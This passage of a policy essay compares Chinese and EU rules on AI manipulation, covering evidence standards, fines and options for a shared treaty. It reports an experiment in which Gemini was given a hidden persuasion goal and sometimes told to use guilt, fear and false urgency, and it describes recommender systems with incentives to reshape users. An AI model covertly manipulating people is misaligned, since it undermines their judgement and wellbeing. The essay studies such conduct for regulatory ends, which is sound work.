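That doesn't make violations of Chinese rules easier to prove in general, since the burden of proof depends on the article. To apply the chatbot measures' ban on emotional manipulation, an official has to show an unreasonable decision and harm to the user's rights. For the short-drama feed, an official has to show almost nothing under Article 8, because it doesn't define what has to be proved. This helps the official, but it also leaves the company unable to disprove addiction, because there is no set standard for it.

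EU law has vague standards too. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for the AI Act's bans as high and partly "highly subjective", and singles out the idea that a technique may distort how people form opinions. A company that disagrees with the Commission's view of such a standard can at least see the evidence, reply and go to court.

These safeguards take time. Goutbeek blames complicated and slow enforcement for the failure of existing EU rules to stop the harm. The investigation of TikTok's addictive design began in February 2024 and had produced no final decision by early December 2026, almost 34 months later. In September 2025, Chinese regulators dealt with five trending lists in under two weeks, reportedly because they carried too much celebrity gossip. Such speed is an advantage only if the regulator has the right target.

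It also matters who has to collect the evidence. Under Article 28 of the 2022 provisions, companies must keep logs and give officials data and technical help. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to write their own risk assessments, so the Commission can build a case partly from what a company knew and ignored. For Chinese chatbots, 董慧娟 and 汪彬 want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a risk test in advance. They have identified a practical problem, because if a small companion app rents its model from a large laboratory, the app's operator may not know why the chatbot produces pleading messages, and the laboratory may never see the conversations.

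UNESCO's texts require no proof because no tribunal hears cases under them. At most, a careful official will describe the risk in an impact assessment before buying the system.

### The price of a breach

ByteDance is a useful example because it runs Douyin in China and TikTok in the EU. It reportedly hoped for revenue of 186 billion US dollars in 2025 (Stokel-Walker), or about 5,900 dollars a second. The table converts yuan to dollars at Just Security's rate of 50 billion yuan to 7.4 billion dollars.

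| Rule | Highest fine | For ByteDance | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 provisions | 100,000 yuan | About 15,000 dollars | 2.5 seconds |
| China's chatbot measures | 200,000 yuan | About 30,000 dollars | 5 seconds |
| Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | About 11.2 billion dollars | 22 days |
| AI Act, Article 5 | 7% of worldwide turnover or 35 million euros, whichever is higher | About 13 billion dollars | 26 days |

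UNESCO cannot impose fines. In cross-border consumer cases, national authorities in the EU must be able to fine a company at least 4% of its turnover in the countries concerned. If that turnover were 2 billion euros, they could fine the company 80 million euros.

The EU figures are maximums, and actual fines can be much lower. In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for the deceptive design of its blue check mark. Even with slow enforcement, though, expected fines are far larger in the EU than in China. If ByteDance had a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act, its expected fine would be about 11 million dollars, some 750 times the maximum under China's 2022 provisions.

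But Chinese authorities can impose larger fines than the 2022 provisions allow. Where a law or administrative regulation sets its own penalty, that penalty applies instead of the one in Article 31. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches, which for ByteDance could mean about 9.3 billion dollars. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for breaking data and security laws. A company whose feed manipulates people by misusing their personal data may therefore face a much larger fine than the one in Article 31.

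Article 31 pairs the fine with an order to suspend updates, which temporarily stops the app from adding new information. If an app brought in a tenth of ByteDance's revenue and lost half its daily income without new videos, the suspension would cost it about 25 million dollars a day, roughly 1,700 times the maximum fine under Article 31. The losses would still take more than 14 months to reach the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act, and by then the app would probably have lost most of its audience.

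A chatbot company can lose users before it is fined, because the authorities can stop new users from registering or close the service. If they find a serious risk, they can summon the company's legal representative. App stores have to check that a companion app has filed its safety assessment, and may have to refuse or remove an app that breaks the rules.

This helps explain why the largest Chinese platforms had withdrawn their chatbot characters by the day the measures took effect. Just Security puts Doubao's monthly users at about 345 million in March 2026 and Qwen's at 166 million. Companies of that size don't close popular features to save 30,000 dollars, though weak profits may have made the decision easier. But the pressure was uneven. Just Security reports that smaller companion apps kept running after the largest platforms shut down their characters, so a user who lost a companion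 on Doubao may have moved to an app that the regulator watches less closely.

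## Shared international rules on how AI may influence people

Governments can forbid the same act without agreeing why it is wrong. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s, recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. China and the EU might similarly agree on how AI may influence people without agreeing on the reasons. Their agreement would be an international alignment norm, a standard shared across countries for how AI systems should behave.

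### Where China and the EU could agree

An agreement could specify the act it forbids, the interest it protects and who is exempt. China might forbid a company from buying 100,000 fake likes for a post because fake popularity disturbs public opinion, while the EU might forbid it because it misleads customers. A treaty could therefore ban the purchase without giving a reason. Negotiators would still have to decide who is exempt, because an exemption for governments would let a ministry buy the same likes to promote its own policies.

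A shared rule that doesn't name the interest it protects works only in clear cases. If a singer's fans agree to play her new song all night from their own accounts, an official worried about public order may call that fake popularity, but a consumer authority may see nothing wrong, because every fan is real. They would then be arguing about the rule's purpose again. To avoid this, the rule has to describe the act precisely, for instance by covering only accounts that are run by software or that one person uses to pose as many people.

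| Subject | China | EU | Prospects for a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs that make minors dependent | Ban in force, stricter draft pending | KIDS Act proposal | Good |
| Faked engagement | Ban for companies that run recommender systems | Ban on fake endorsements of products; largest platforms must assess the risk from bots | Good for companies, poor for governments |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Ban for all ages | Proposal for minors | Good for minors, fair for adults |
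| Influence on public opinion | Forbidden or required, depending on the message | Mostly lawful, with risk duties for the largest platforms | Poor |
| State direction of content | Required of platforms | Free-expression law limits it | Very poor |

Even the promising subjects for shared rules have gaps. EU consumer law forbids traders from faking reviews and endorsements to promote products, but it doesn't cover someone who buys likes for a political rumour. The two sides at least share a concern about chatbots. In a July 2026 report on American companion apps, Xin Yanyan and colleagues describe emotional dependence and manipulation as growing risks and point to suicides of minors who used such apps.

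Careful wording would not bring China and the EU to agree on how platforms may influence public opinion. Chinese platforms have a duty to move patriotic stories up their trending lists, while European platforms can choose whether to do so. Negotiators could use a word such as "harmful" to avoid the disagreement, but each government would then interpret it differently, as governments can with UNESCO's paragraph on autonomy and social division.

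### Four things to measure

A shared rule is of little use unless inspectors in different countries reach the same finding from the same evidence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which researchers can try to measure separately.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises the reward it gets in training. Suppose a feed can show a man one of two videos. He would watch the first for 5 minutes, and it would not change his tastes, so he would also watch for 5 minutes in each later session. He would watch the second for only 4 minutes, but it would interest him in a subject on which his behaviour is easy to predict, so he would watch for 7 minutes in each later session. Training that rewards only today's viewing favours the first video, but training that rewards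 total viewing over ten sessions favours the second, because 4 + (9 × 7) = 67 minutes and 10 × 5 = 50.

Carroll and colleagues use a diagram of causes to find such incentives. The incentive exists if a path runs from the system's choice, through the person's state of mind, to the system's reward. An inspector could check this from the training set-up without studying any users. The longer the period over which a company optimises, the more chances the system has to increase its reward by changing people. Several platforms have considered longer periods, partly to get rid of clickbait, but this may make their systems more likely to change users.

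An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits from novels and web pages without being rewarded for them. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, meaning that the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective. They don't attribute a mind to it or excuse its designers. One possible test is to change the consequences of the system's choices and retrain it. If the second video no longer led to longer sessions and the retrained system stopped recommending it, the original choice was probably strategic rather than accidental. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* interprets "purposefully" in the AI Act in the same way, to separate systematic patterns from random behaviour.

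Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Asking them whether they know is unreliable, since they may misunderstand the system or tend to answer yes. A better proxy is whether they can predict what it will do. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, and that someone who knows about the influence but doesn't assent to it is being coerced. But a woman who knows exactly why her feed keeps her awake and watches anyway doesn't seem coerced, because she can still put the phone down.

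Harm is the hardest element to measure because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A feed could be compared with a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's app or no app at all, and people's views also change without any algorithm. Researchers could measure whether a feed leaves its users more critical of their government than a chronological one would have, but that would not settle whether the difference is a harm. Carroll and colleagues expect such judgements to be "politically fraught" even within one country, and they would be more so between China and the EU.

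One proposal is to ask users in advance how much time they want to spend on an app next month, and to ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This would help a student who means to watch for ten minutes and stops after forty. It would help less with children, since neither China nor the EU treats a twelve-year-old's wishes as decisive. Platforms would also have a reason to word the first question so that users name as much time as possible.

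The existing tests match the four elements only roughly:

| Element | Closest Chinese test | Closest EU test |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Ban on models that lead users into addiction (2022 provisions, Article 8) | Ban on relying solely on engagement signals for minors (KIDS Act proposal) |
| Intent | Ban on making dependence a goal of the service (chatbot measures, Article 10) | "Purposefully manipulative" techniques (AI Act, Article 5) |
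| Covertness | Duty to publish an algorithm's basic principles (2022 provisions, Article 16) | "Subliminal" techniques (AI Act, Article 5) and labels on advertising (Digital Services Act, Article 26) |
| Harm | Damage to the user's rights and interests (chatbot measures, Article 8) | Significant harm (AI Act, Article 5) |

The tests for incentives are the most promising basis for a shared standard. An engineer in China or the EU can establish what a company trained its system to maximise, and the answer doesn't depend on whether she thinks public calm matters more than free choice. But she needs access to the system, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

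### An experiment on 10,101 people

Language models are easier to study than feeds, because researchers can recruit people, give a model a hidden goal and record what happens. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They work for Google DeepMind, which developed the model.

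Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements, and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five turns while it secretly tried to move them towards one side. In one version, the researchers instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made small choices that they believed were real, such as whether to donate part of a three-dollar bonus.

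The table shows the percentage of people who switched sides after starting on the opposite side. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini did much better than the cards on investment and policy. On supplements it did better only when the researchers told it to manipulate. (The paper reports these results as odds ratios. On investment, for example, the odds of switching were 3.44 times as high with manipulation as with the cards.)

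The researchers also counted eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when they had asked it to be manipulative and in 8.8% when they hadn't. But the increase in manipulative replies did not lead to a statistically significant increase in the number of people who switched sides on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences.

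So most of Gemini's advantage over the cards on policy may have come from ordinary persuasion, or from a conversation being more absorbing than a card. Akbulut and colleagues accordingly call their measure "persuasive efficacy". But Gemini had a hidden goal in both versions, so if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, even the politer version was manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar definition and studies whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter the shift in people's beliefs. This design is useful because an effect that disappears once people know about it probably depended on their not knowing.

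Counting tactics fits the autonomy account, since a guilt trip counts whether or not it works. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm". They use changes in beliefs and choices as a proxy for "outcome harm", which is closer to the welfare account. But nobody lost more than a small bonus, and some of the people Gemini persuaded to choose the safer fund might have been better off with it in real life. The experiment doesn't test the social-order account, because it covers only one-to-one conversations.

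It also couldn't have tested the AI Act's threshold, since researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to test a model. If a common rule used the same threshold, regulators would have to wait for real victims or extrapolate from low-stakes experiments. A rule based on tactics would let them test a model before its release.

Two other results suggest that a single global test would be difficult to design. Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that passes in one country may fail in another. None of the participants lived in China or the EU. A language model used to detect the manipulative tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of difficult ones. When experts labelled some of the difficult replies, their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0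 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they agreed with lay raters no better than chance. Two governments would probably find it even harder to agree on which replies are manipulative.

### The texts that already exist

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the nearest thing to a common standard among Western developers. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the code's definition, a model poses this risk if it makes it easier to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people or a few important decision-makers.

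The code covers roughly what the AI Act's ban on manipulation misses. For example, a model that slightly influences ten million voters may not significantly harm any of them, but it is a clear case under the code. The ban better fits a chatbot that seriously harms one lonely user. The code is broad because it also applies to persuasion and doesn't require deception, but developers only have to assess and reduce the risk, not eliminate it. They must normally bring in independent evaluators too. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

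China's counterpart is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, a non-binding technical document. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it recommends more than 30 measures for developers, service providers and users, and calls for global rules through the UN and other bodies. An expert quoted in China Daily describes it as a step towards international norms.

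The framework covers a much wider range of risks than the code. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), the 2024 version already listed information cocoons, "cognitive warfare" and challenges to the traditional social order. China Daily (2025) reports that the new version describes AI as "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education". A chatbot that tells a woman she can live happily without children might count as a small part of that risk, even if it is honest and she asked for its opinion.

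The framework also covers dangers that worry Western governments. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. China's safety standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, likewise concentrates on services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society.

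The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Its *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) starts from "cognitive autonomy", people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. The declaration is unusual in warning about public bodies as well as private companies. It suggests that manipulation may be subliminal, exploit weaknesses or biases, or interfere with independent decision-making, but it leaves the line between acceptable persuasion and manipulation to public debate in each country.

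The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, requires countries that ratify it to take measures to respect individual autonomy and protect people's ability to form opinions freely. It covers public authorities, but countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. They can also choose how to deal with private companies. The convention doesn't define manipulation, and China didn't take part in negotiating it.

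China belongs to the UN, whose General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. It excludes military AI and is not a treaty negotiation. The Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which may be more useful for this subject at first, because experts could agree on how to measure a model's use of guilt or false urgency before governments agree on what to forbid.

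Some developers have written stricter rules than any in these texts. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells its models not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and to treat any influence they would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also bars businesses that build on Claude from turning it against their users' interests. These rules protect users' autonomy regardless of how much harm the influence causes, and they apply across borders because the same model is used in many countries. But a company can change its rules at any time, and written rules don't show how a model actually behaves.

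| Text | Influence it addresses | Interest it protects | Treatment of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Large-scale distortion of beliefs or behaviour | Democratic processes and fundamental rights | Applies only to developers that sign |
| China's Framework 2.0 | A wide range of social and information risks | National security, the public interest and social order | Guidance mainly for developers, providers and users |
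| Council of Europe declaration | Subliminal or exploitative influence | Cognitive autonomy | Covered, but not binding |
| Council of Europe convention | No specific act | Autonomy and free formation of opinions | Covered, with a national security exemption |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | Hidden agendas and psychological exploitation | The user's own judgement | The company decides |

### The case for a narrow rule

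These texts agree on too little for a general ban on AI manipulation. A treaty could still forbid a few specific acts:

- using automated accounts, or one person posing as many, to make something look more popular than it is
- making a companion chatbot pressure users to stay after they ask to leave
- giving minors features that the company knows, or should know, lead to compulsive use or emotional dependence

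An inspector could establish the first from account records and the second from a transcript. The third is harder to establish, but the inspector could rely on a company's own tests. None of the three requires China and the EU to agree on why manipulation is wrong, whether because it reduces autonomy, harms welfare or causes public disorder.

Financial regulation offers a precedent for countries cooperating even when they define manipulation differently. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the US but not in the UK. The securities regulators of both countries, and of China, still share evidence under a common international memorandum. Similar cooperation would help with bot networks, since the people who run them, the platform and the audience may be in three different countries. The comparison is limited because traders everywhere want prices that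 reflect real supply and demand, but not all governments want trending lists that reflect what people are really searching for.

A narrow rule would also leave out ordinary ranking, the most common form of influence. A company could obey all three bans and still run a feed that fills up with videos about weight loss. This omission is a fair criticism of a treaty meant to solve the whole problem, but it matters less if the treaty sets a minimum and lets each country go further. However, companies could then cite that minimum when lobbying against stricter national laws.

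### Would it lend legitimacy to censorship?

In 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct for information security at the UN. States would have pledged to cooperate in curbing information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability, or their spiritual and cultural environment. A treaty against AI manipulation could revive this idea under a more attractive name. An official who deletes posts about a strike could claim to be meeting an international obligation, and other governments that had signed the treaty would find it harder to object.

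Even a precise ban on fake accounts carries this risk. A platform has to learn something about who its users are to detect one person posing as a thousand people, and a government could use the same information to find a critic who writes under a false name.

Supporters can reply, correctly, that China already controls opinion without a treaty and needs no new powers to do so, but this doesn't answer the worry about respectability. A better reply is to write the treaty so that governments would struggle to use it to justify censorship. It could leave the content of messages unregulated, protect the use of pseudonyms and state that it gives no government authority to restrict lawful speech. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) describes Framework 2.0 as guarding against threats to "national security, public interest" and more. The treaty's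 definitions should leave out terms like these, which are so broad that almost any act could count as a threat.

The treaty should also bind governments, but negotiations would probably fail on this point. China is unlikely to accept limits on how it directs opinion, and European states insisted on a national security exemption in the AI Act. Exempting governments would matter little for the rules on chatbots and minors, since few governments run companion apps. It would defeat much of the purpose of the rules on faked engagement, because states run some of the most damaging bot networks. A treaty covering only chatbots and minors would still be worth having, but one that banned private bots and exempted state ones probably wouldn't be, because it would mainly help governments remove their competitors.

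### Is autonomy a European value?

Another objection is that a common rule would export a European idea of manipulation. In many societies people expect guidance from their families, communities or the state, and may not regard it as an intrusion. Xin prefers rules built around social relationships, whereas American laws emphasise individual choice, and this contrast reflects a real difference in outlook. A treaty that defined manipulation as a loss of individual autonomy could condemn guidance that its recipients welcome.

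The three bans avoid most of this because they don't mention autonomy. Chinese law also shows some respect for a person's own decisions. It lets users switch off personalised recommendations and forbids chatbots from keeping them talking when they want to leave. China also endorsed UNESCO's language on autonomous decision-making. A government's preference for guiding people is weak evidence that those people want guidance, especially where they can't safely say otherwise. The Gemini experiment found that Indians and Britons responded differently to an AI system with a hidden goal, but it didn't find that either group minded less, so it doesn't support the objection either.

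The objection is reasonable when a system secretly steers adults for their own good. If an app hides gambling content from a father without telling him, a family in Chengdu may be grateful and a family in Copenhagen may be furious. The EU's ban on manipulative AI usually doesn't cover such cases, and a treaty would do better to leave them to national law.
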